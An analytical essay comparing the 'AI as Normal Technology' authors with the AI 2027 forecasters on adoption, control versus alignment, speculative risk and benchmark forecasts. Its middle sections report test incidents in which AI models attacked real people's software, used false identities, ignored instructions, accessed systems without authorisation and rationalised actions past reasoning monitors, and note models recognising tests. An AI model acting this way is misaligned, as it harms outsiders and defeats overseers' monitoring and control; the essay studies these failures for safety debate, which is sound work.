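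In the forecasters' account, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to doctors, this is weak evidence, because it doesn't distinguish using AI to draft a memo from using it to decide a policy. For the military, he cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. In *AI 2027* this doesn't happen until late 2026. But a contract is closer to deployment than to diffusion, and Alexander acknowledges that he doesn't know the details of how the military uses AI.

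Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the general argument about aggressive adopters by saying that recklessness often fails. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Factories, mines and steamboat companies also once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedy to work for AI, one industry at a time.

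That remedy needs a regulator who can see what the adopter is doing and stop it. A city can revoke a robotaxi company's licence, but no comparable body regulates a president's staff or an army, and much of what an army does is secret. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise at least part of this problem. Their essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that they thought needed deeper analysis.

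Excluding armed forces is reasonable for an essay mainly about the economy, but they are one of the forecasters' three key adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals, law firms and factories can't show that armed forces will adopt AI slowly, particularly if each fears that a rival will adopt it first. The forecasters have no good public data on military adoption either. Neither contract values nor surveys of working hours show which decisions officers leave to AI.

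## Whether AI can be controlled without being aligned

The more work people hand over to AI, the more it matters what happens when the AI does something they didn't want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on control, which limits the harm an AI can do whatever its aims are. The AI 2027 forecasters want control too, but they expect it to fail once AI is much more capable than people, and they think safety will then depend on alignment.

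Neither side assumes that capabilities will stop rising. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps, in which more capable AI gains more power and powerful AI then escapes human control. They want to prevent the first step by keeping power away from AI systems, however capable. They say that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about this, and so try to ensure that even an immensely powerful AI would not act against human interests.

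### The case for control

Narayanan and Kapoor think a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is a case of misuse. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. He finds out what they have posted online, has an AI write each of them a personal email, and then uses the passwords he collects. The AI receives only a request for a persuasive email, which could equally have come from a marketing department. Training it to refuse such requests would deny the criminal its help, but honest marketers would lose a useful tool. The developer could give the model far more information about its users, but an attacker might then use the model to steal that information.

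Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be downstream of the model, at the point where a criminal tries to use its output. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which were developed to stop human attackers but work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Against biological weapons, they propose screening purchases of the necessary materials. They still credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and discouraging casual misuse.

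Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same approach to AI that goes wrong without any criminal involved. They prefer methods between leaving every safety decision to the AI and having a person approve each action. If every action needed approval, people would soon approve everything without checking, or a less careful competitor would win the business. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when a system in use behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires, so an AI that books a company's travel might see the staff calendar but not the payroll. Engineers can also make actions reversible, add circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and use simpler, more reliable AIs to oversee more capable ones.

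Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to fail in minor roles before anyone trusts them with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it an important job. A harder case is an AI that pretends to be aligned until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an important engineering problem. They say defenders can examine the inside of the system, use other AIs to detect deception, and fall back on downstream defences if both fail.

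The point about context in AI as Normal Technology is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A criminal who uses a model for phishing doesn't tell it his plan, so the model can't judge his purpose. But when an AI chooses a harmful way to finish a harmless task, no user with a hidden purpose is directing it, and better training might prevent that choice. The difficulty of recognising a criminal's purpose is therefore no reason to expect less from alignment in the second case.

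### Guarding against a hostile intelligence service

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander began by accepting much of this. He agreed that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. A mediocre control system even helps humanity survive in *AI 2027*'s more hopeful ending. He also agreed that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent.

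His next premise, that AI will become much more capable, depends on superintelligence being possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If they are right, most of the rest of his argument is much weaker.

Alexander then argued that defences against phishing would not work against such an AI. He borrowed a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some common sense will stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. According to Alexander, people facing such an enemy turn from cybersecurity to espionage methods, such as making sure their own agents are loyal. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

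He named three assumptions that make ordinary cybersecurity easier and said that a hostile superintelligence would violate them. The last two columns of this table go beyond what he wrote:

| Assumption | Alexander's reason it usually holds | How AI might break it | Does this need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders know who some of their friends are | A spam filter isn't plotting against its user | A misaligned AI is itself working as a monitor | No |
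| Attackers devote limited resources to any one target | Ordinary hackers lack the means of a state | Thousands of fast AIs work on the same target | Not necessarily |
| Attackers can't escape or change the legal order for good | Hackers evade justice only for a time | AIs gain lasting influence over governments | Probably |

Mossad's officers are human, and it is formidable because it has many capable people, a large budget and a state behind it. A large number of AIs no cleverer than those officers might be formidable too. The comparison therefore works with a weaker premise than Alexander used, and Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss it just by denying that superintelligence is possible. But it also makes the forecasters' timetable look less safe, since they expect control to hold while AI is close to human level.

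The Mossad comparison doesn't support relying on alignment alone, either. Intelligence services check their officers' loyalty and also restrict what each officer can see, because the checks sometimes fail. Alexander summed up his side's strategy as avoiding "having Mossad want to kill us in the first place". That is better than fighting Mossad, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI won't want to kill people.

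Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy also has a weak premise. They say control is much more tractable if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and especially if it isn't superhumanly persuasive. In experiments since then, AI has changed people's opinions more effectively than champion debaters did. The experiments didn't test whether AI could persuade a supervisor to switch off a safeguard, but they make the premise less plausible than it was in April 2025.

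### What both sides signed

In the sixth point of their joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is unsolved for current AI systems. They expect AIs to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, be careful how much they trust it, and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

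Both sides also support alignment research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, understand its internal workings, supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and predict how its training will carry over to new situations. At the same time, they want control mechanisms that work even if nobody solves alignment.

The signatories say explicitly that alignment should not be the last or only line of defence, but they don't say the same of control. They also call alignment research important, so in practice they recommend using both. This position still commits the forecasters to more than it does Narayanan and Kapoor, who had never wanted to rely on alignment.

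The two sides still disagree about what happens as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful and other mechanisms will help manage the effects of deployment. The three forecasters who signed agree about weaker systems, but they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI because they expect the other mechanisms to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

The two sides would therefore draw different lessons from several years of successful control. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a good record in minor roles justifies giving a system a larger one. The forecasters would see that record as weak evidence that the same controls would work on a far more capable successor. A footnote to the statement's next point, on limits to AI's authority, leaves open the possibility of handing important decisions to AIs that people have rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately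 controlled.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. To measure everything they could do, it left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by a model from OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

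In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to accept the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no AI tried to break out of the part of the test system meant to contain it.

This is good evidence for downstream defences. The maintainer of a public project has to be wary of code from strangers whether a person or an AI wrote it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The AI's attempt at persuasion also failed. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real situations, and this agent's behaviour has so far matched that prediction.

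But the institute said that in several cases the margin had been narrow. Human vigilance stopped the AI, rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable one. The institute was also slow to notice. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff discovered them only when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise itself.

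The institute had also granted access too freely. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as AI improved. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, partly because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A government body that specialises in AI risk had therefore been relying on alignment where it lacked control, which the joint statement had warned against eight months earlier.

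The circumstances were unusual. The public can't use Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the exercise. But in other runs the AI had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the exercise. The institute has since decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and that monitors must be able to block an action while a test is running. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

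### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less serious than incidents it had reported over the summer. It informed the White House and the agencies concerned. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

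Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe this as institutions learning from small failures. Nobody had put Claude in charge of a government website, little harm followed, and Anthropic responded by applying least privilege. But least privilege is one of the oldest ideas in computer security, and Anthropic applied it only afterwards.

The summer incidents make early detection look less dependable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. The search missed the fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August. Anthropic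 then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

These institutions caught failures before they did great harm, but they also granted access too soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods worked fairly well where someone had applied them. Their prediction that organisations will withhold access until a system has proved itself was less accurate, since even organisations that specialise in AI safety gave systems more access than was safe, sometimes without knowing it. The forecasters' central claim remains untested, because none of these models was superintelligent and the forecasters had always expected control to work at this level of capability.

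### When a monitor depends on what it monitors

The institute's follow-up research complicates the idea that control can work whatever an AI's aims. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation with no internet access. They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When they asked it separately, after about four pieces, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

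The model often justified its actions by reasoning, on grounds the researchers judged invalid, that the maintainer must be simulated. The researchers suspected that its training had rewarded whichever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but they didn't know enough about that training to be sure. This matters for control because some monitors read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the problem in one of the company's earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

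In a hypothetical example, an AI misbehaves in 20 runs out of 100, and a monitor catches 90% of them and misses two. If the AI's justifications lower the monitor's success rate to 50%, it misses ten. If better alignment then reduces misbehaviour to one run in 100, it goes unnoticed in only one run in 200, even with the poorer monitor. Control therefore doesn't require alignment, but a monitor of this kind works much better on an AI that reasons honestly. Restricting access is less vulnerable to the AI's justifications, because a disconnected AI can't reach a stranger's software project whatever reasons it gives.

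Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra's output usually described the results it was given as fabricated. Four other models attempted to deliver the code in 0.3% to 8% of runs. The remaining two, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, never did.

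That may be progress in alignment. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Even without that problem, 300 runs with no attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1%, and a company might run an AI agent millions of times.

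This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bad systems will fail in minor roles first. Mythos 5 answered direct questions correctly but then did the wrong thing in a long task, so a company that only asked questions would have given it a more important role. Anthropic had already deployed the model in June, the month before the institute's test. Trial periods can still work, but only if the trial resembles the job and the AI doesn't behave better because it recognises a trial.

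## Whether to act on risks that cannot be given reliable probabilities

Mythos 5 did little harm when it misbehaved in the British test. Nobody knows how likely it is that a more capable AI acting in the same way would cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, and they think governments should not restrict AI based on anyone's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. The forecasters think this reasoning leaves societies unprepared for disasters.

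### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further observation or research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected only how imprecisely they had measured its path. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the estimate peaked at 2.8%, then fell to 0.001% after new telescope observations.

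AI as Normal Technology does not count nuclear war as a speculative risk, because its probability is above zero. If an analyst gives it a 10% chance in the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more research is unlikely to remove it. The paper argues that catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid. The fear that an AI told to make paperclips might seize the world's resources depends on assumptions about AI systems and how people deploy them, and research could show whether those assumptions are true.

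A speculative risk is not necessarily hard to quantify. The asteroid was speculative but had a very good probability estimate, while nuclear war has neither feature:

| Risk | Might the true risk be zero? | Basis for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid YR4 in early 2025 | Yes | Physics and measurements of its orbit |
| Car accident | No | Insurers' records |
| Nuclear war | No | Judgement, with little precedent |
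| Catastrophic misalignment | Yes, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | Judgement, with no precedent |

Governments also acted on the asteroid while the threat was still speculative. A 1% chance of impact requires American officials to notify other agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) to notify other countries (NASA, 2025). The network also coordinated further observations. According to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, a second UN-backed group began discussing how to respond. IAWN ended the alert on 24 February, when its *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability of impact at 0.004%. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently support all these steps, because they restricted nobody's freedom and astronomers could explain how they had calculated the probability.

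### Why they distrust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make their fullest case against AI risk probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a *reference class*, as insurers do with car accidents. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that they would probably imply a very low risk,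 but only from current technology.

The second way is to use a precise model, as a poker player does. Scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

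Policymakers who want to use such a number can multiply it by the size of the loss. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, they treat an outcome with value U and a 10% probability as if it were certain to happen and had a value of 0.1 × U. They then choose the policy whose benefits most exceed its costs. Suppose, as an illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that restricting AI would halve its probability but sacrifice $1 trillion of benefits:

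| Probability of catastrophe | Expected saving from halving it | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 trillion | Yes |
| 3% (the AI experts' median) | $1.5 trillion | Yes |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | $0.19 trillion | No |

The restriction is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%, so the answer depends on which group the policymaker believes. The assumption that restrictions would halve the risk is just as doubtful, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions might increase it. Some people regard extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, even a tiny probability would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

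Track records might show which forecasters to trust. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the newsletter essay, a product manager at Metaculus defended probabilities partly because forecasters who give them can be held to account. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records are enough for very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on one common scoring rule.

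That figure overstates the problem. The two forecasters would give their honest best estimate for 99% of events, and much of the difference in their scores would come from which events each happened to get. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. But skill on those questions might not carry over to AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds.

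Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, agree that ordinary risk analysis fails for advanced AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They nonetheless propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios, much like *AI 2027*, and that independent insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their precedent is an American programme that asks insurers what they would lose in imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. But those insurers assume the attack happens and estimate only the damage, so the precedent offers little help with the probability, which is the number in dispute.

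### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open models, which anyone can download and run, restricts the people who would have used them and owes them a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's guess is good enough. Paying for research on AI risk restricts nobody, so it needs less justification.

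In his dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan predicted that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed measures against speculative risks. He cited the opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Some of it came from companies protecting their interests, but some came from scholars who thought the government was overreaching.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander challenged Narayanan and Kapoor to apply the same standard to their own concern that AI will entrench discrimination, since people also disagree about that. More basically, the principle accounts for the people a government would restrict but not the people it would protect. Liberal states restrict freedom to prevent harm to others, sometimes before anyone has shown that harm will occur. For example, a company can't sell a new drug until it has given regulators evidence that the drug is safe. Narayanan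 and Kapoor could answer that regulators know from many earlier drugs how often new ones turn out to be dangerous. But then the disagreement is again about the quality of the evidence, and the argument from legitimacy adds less than it first seems to.

They have since stated their position less absolutely. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but says it needs a stronger justification than acting on demonstrated harm does, especially when less restrictive measures are available.

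### Nuclear war and social trust

Alexander called the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent, arguing that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the lower quartile of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile was 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. He argued that no sensible forecaster would rely only on the historical rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, because that rate would stay the same even if a leader announced an attack on live television. He added that a god who knew the future would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%.

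The example of nuclear war is a good objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy. Governments work hard to prevent nuclear war without a precise model or an agreed probability, so the lack of these cannot by itself be a reason to do nothing about AI. The example doesn't refute the definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that analysts agree about nuclear war, only that its risk is above zero and that research is unlikely to settle it.

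Estimates of AI risk vary more. The upper Metaculus quartile is 2.5 times the lower, while the AI experts' upper quartile in the extinction tournament was 48 times the lower, though the questions were not the same. Alexander accepted that AI was the harder case but thought the difference was one of degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that the lack of a reference class for AI was "a matter of degree, not kind". Both sides therefore need to say how much evidence is enough to justify a given policy, but neither has done so.

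Narayanan and Kapoor count the erosion of social trust among the harms that deserve attention, but as Alexander also pointed out, nobody has a precise model of how AI might cause it. It isn't certain that AI will reduce trust at all, so the risk appears to be speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition. They could reply that earlier technologies caused similar disruption, and that remedies such as supporting the free press restrict people very little. That would be reasonable, but the decision to act would then depend more on how much a remedy restricts people than on whether the risk is speculative.

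### The lesson of early 2020

Alexander's main example of the danger of waiting is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" knew about the rise but thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, though he was becoming more worried. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters, who in effect treated a danger as unimportant because it depended on unproven assumptions. Delay can be very harmful when something grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, there will be about 25 times as many after two weeks.

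He anticipated the objection that he had picked a convenient example, and offered a possible counterexample, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. He replied that he only wanted people to use the best tools they had, including expert judgement and common sense, and not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. One example is enough to support that advice, but it can't show how often alarming extrapolations come true. A government that took drastic action in response to every one would do a great deal of damage.

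There was also better evidence for the danger of COVID-19 than there is for AI catastrophe. Experts knew about past pandemics, and anyone could see cases rising. Alexander acknowledged the precedents but recalled that people at the time still claimed there was "no evidence" for a pandemic. Narayanan had asked Cotra for evidence like the rising case numbers. He said that people who want governments to intervene should propose something continuous and observable, tied to the real world, that would show the danger approaching. Otherwise, he said, their argument has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow.

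The forecasters now have something like a measure of AI capability, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. No such measure exists for the danger. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how that number relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

The pandemic also offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred approach. Stockpiling masks and preparing to make tests would have been sensible in January 2020 even if the new virus had died out, because another would have come eventually. Closing schools that month would have required much more confidence.

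### Ignoring a risk, or preparing without a number

Alexander conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit recommendation about speculative risks as a category. But he thought they were suggesting that policymakers should not focus on such risks, and he feared that this meant ignoring "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for events that people's models fail to account for.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they did not want governments to do nothing about existential risk from AI. They prefer measures that would help at many levels of risk. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and they expect defences against criminals who use AI to give some protection against misaligned AI too.

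Alexander's worry is more justified when protecting against one danger increases another. Narayanan and Kapoor say policies should be helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Yet they cautiously support open model releases, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They add that governments should be ready to change course.

A commenter on the newsletter essay asked why policies must help if the risk is negligible but don't have to help if it is high. The commenter also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would increase existential risk when they thought nobody could estimate that risk. A footnote to the essay partly answers the first question by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it offers no protection if the risk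 turns out to be high.

### Preparing for something decades away

In his last argument, Alexander supposed that Narayanan and Kapoor were right to expect transformative AI much later than the forecasters do. He wrote that people should start preparing even if the crisis is 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away. He noted that people often wish earlier generations had acted sooner on problems such as climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. He agreed that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, but thought that some basic precautions could still be worthwhile.

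A rough calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose the $100 trillion catastrophe has a 10% probability, and a $10 billion programme would reduce this to 9.9%. The reduction is worth $100 billion if the catastrophe is imminent. If people discount future losses by 3% a year, it is worth about $23 billion for a catastrophe 50 years away, but only $5 billion for one 100 years away. Distance alone therefore doesn't rule out preparing early. But the result depends on the 10% estimate, so the argument is strongest for precautions that are cheap or have other benefits.

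Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can't plan usefully beyond a certain horizon. They draw a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but not for electricity or computers. Narayanan told Cotra that a world of companies run entirely by AI lies beyond this horizon, and that people don't know enough to discuss it meaningfully.

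Alexander's examples don't fully answer this, because people understood those problems, at least in outline, long before they became severe. But some preparation doesn't require detailed foresight. Governments chartered the asteroid warning network in 2013, over a decade before anyone saw YR4, so they had a way to share observations and issue warnings when it appeared. AI is harder to prepare for because nobody has agreed what to measure or what result should trigger action. Narayanan told Cotra that he would strongly favour one step in this direction, which is letting outsiders see how far AI companies defer to their own systems. He thought this would restrict companies much less than a ban on open models.

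Narayanan and Kapoor have left several of the forecasters' objections unanswered. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they did not respond to Alexander's comparisons with nuclear war, social trust or COVID-19. Their 2026 essay on government intervention is about people misusing AI and does not return to catastrophic misalignment.

Cotra's question about timing is probably the hardest one for AI as Normal Technology. She imagined a trial in 2027 finding that AI could help students make smallpox. Governments might then wish they had limited open models in 2025, since they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Narayanan agreed that keeping the option to restrict them would be valuable, but said he would need much more evidence to justify the downsides. He expected regular testing to give earlier warning, and thought that if no warning came, the most likely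 reason would be that people hadn't measured enough of the right things. His readiness to change course therefore depends on governments measuring the right things before the models are public.

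## The joint statement's predictions, checked against 2026

The joint statement that both sides signed in November 2025 contains forecasts as well as policy, and a year later some of the forecasts can be checked. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. There, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning and security researcher, failed to find any strong disagreement about the next few years. Carlini drafted the statement from his conversations with the others at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announced that the statement was coming and thanked Carlini for organising it.

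The version that Asterisk published makes eleven points:

1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon.
3. AI will probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
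8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the capacity to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

Only points 3, 4 and 5 are forecasts that can be checked against events. Points 1 and 2 depend mostly on how the signatories define strong AGI, and points 6 to 11 are mainly about safety and policy.

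### Benchmark scores

The signatories expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning that it would match or beat expert humans on every task in them. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025. These benchmarks range from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to tests of programming and machine learning. The signatories thought a single AI system might do all this without special tuning for each test.

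They said the same could be true of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests built around puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. They included the third version, which launched four months after the statement came out. Scores have since risen very quickly:

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
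| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The earlier scores are from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Mowshowitz reported the recent ones in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both from November 2026.

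People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so only the 100% score looks like saturation, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed an adapted set-up to reach it. Such adaptations can change scores a lot. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6, did better on the same test after the company changed two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed its record of past work. A business using the model would switch these settings on, so the higher score is a fair guide to what the model can do in practice. It is a worse guide to which company has the better model, because each company could adapt the set-up to suit its own model.

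Humanity's Last Exam, which the signatories also named, consists of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. A percentage score alone can't show that AI has saturated it, because the signatories compare the AI with an expert in each question's field. A model could score below 100% and still beat every specialist on questions in their own field, especially if a few of the official answers are wrong.

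Point 3 is likely to come true on schedule if results on other tests follow the same pattern as ARC-AGI. But both sides predicted it, so it wouldn't favor either. They disagree about *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what people use it to measure. A typing test, for example, measures typing speed well but is a poor guide to whether someone would make a good secretary. Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI benchmarks have the same limitation. In their view, an AI could be superhuman at fixing the software faults in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers.

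The AI 2027 forecasters agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but think it is smaller than AI as Normal Technology suggests. They put particular weight on RE-Bench and HCAST, two METR benchmarks that cover machine learning research and software. Their position is easier to defend for these benchmarks than for most, because the tasks resemble the work whose automation they forecast.

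Epoch AI has since published something close to a direct test of construct validity, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks and should have scored about the same if the index were a good measure of ability at Epoch's work. No model met the standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

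These results support Narayanan and Kapoor, though the testing covered only one small employer's work. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and an average of 82% is not very far from the standard. The forecasters could reasonably say that the speed at which the gap closes is what matters, and that can't be measured from one round of testing.

### Booking a flight

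Point 4 contains several predictions that need separate checks. One is that none of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They compared the AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send a customer to London by accident. An AI might get lost in the website's menus, fail to book a flight and then lie about it. The forecasters thought developers would fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

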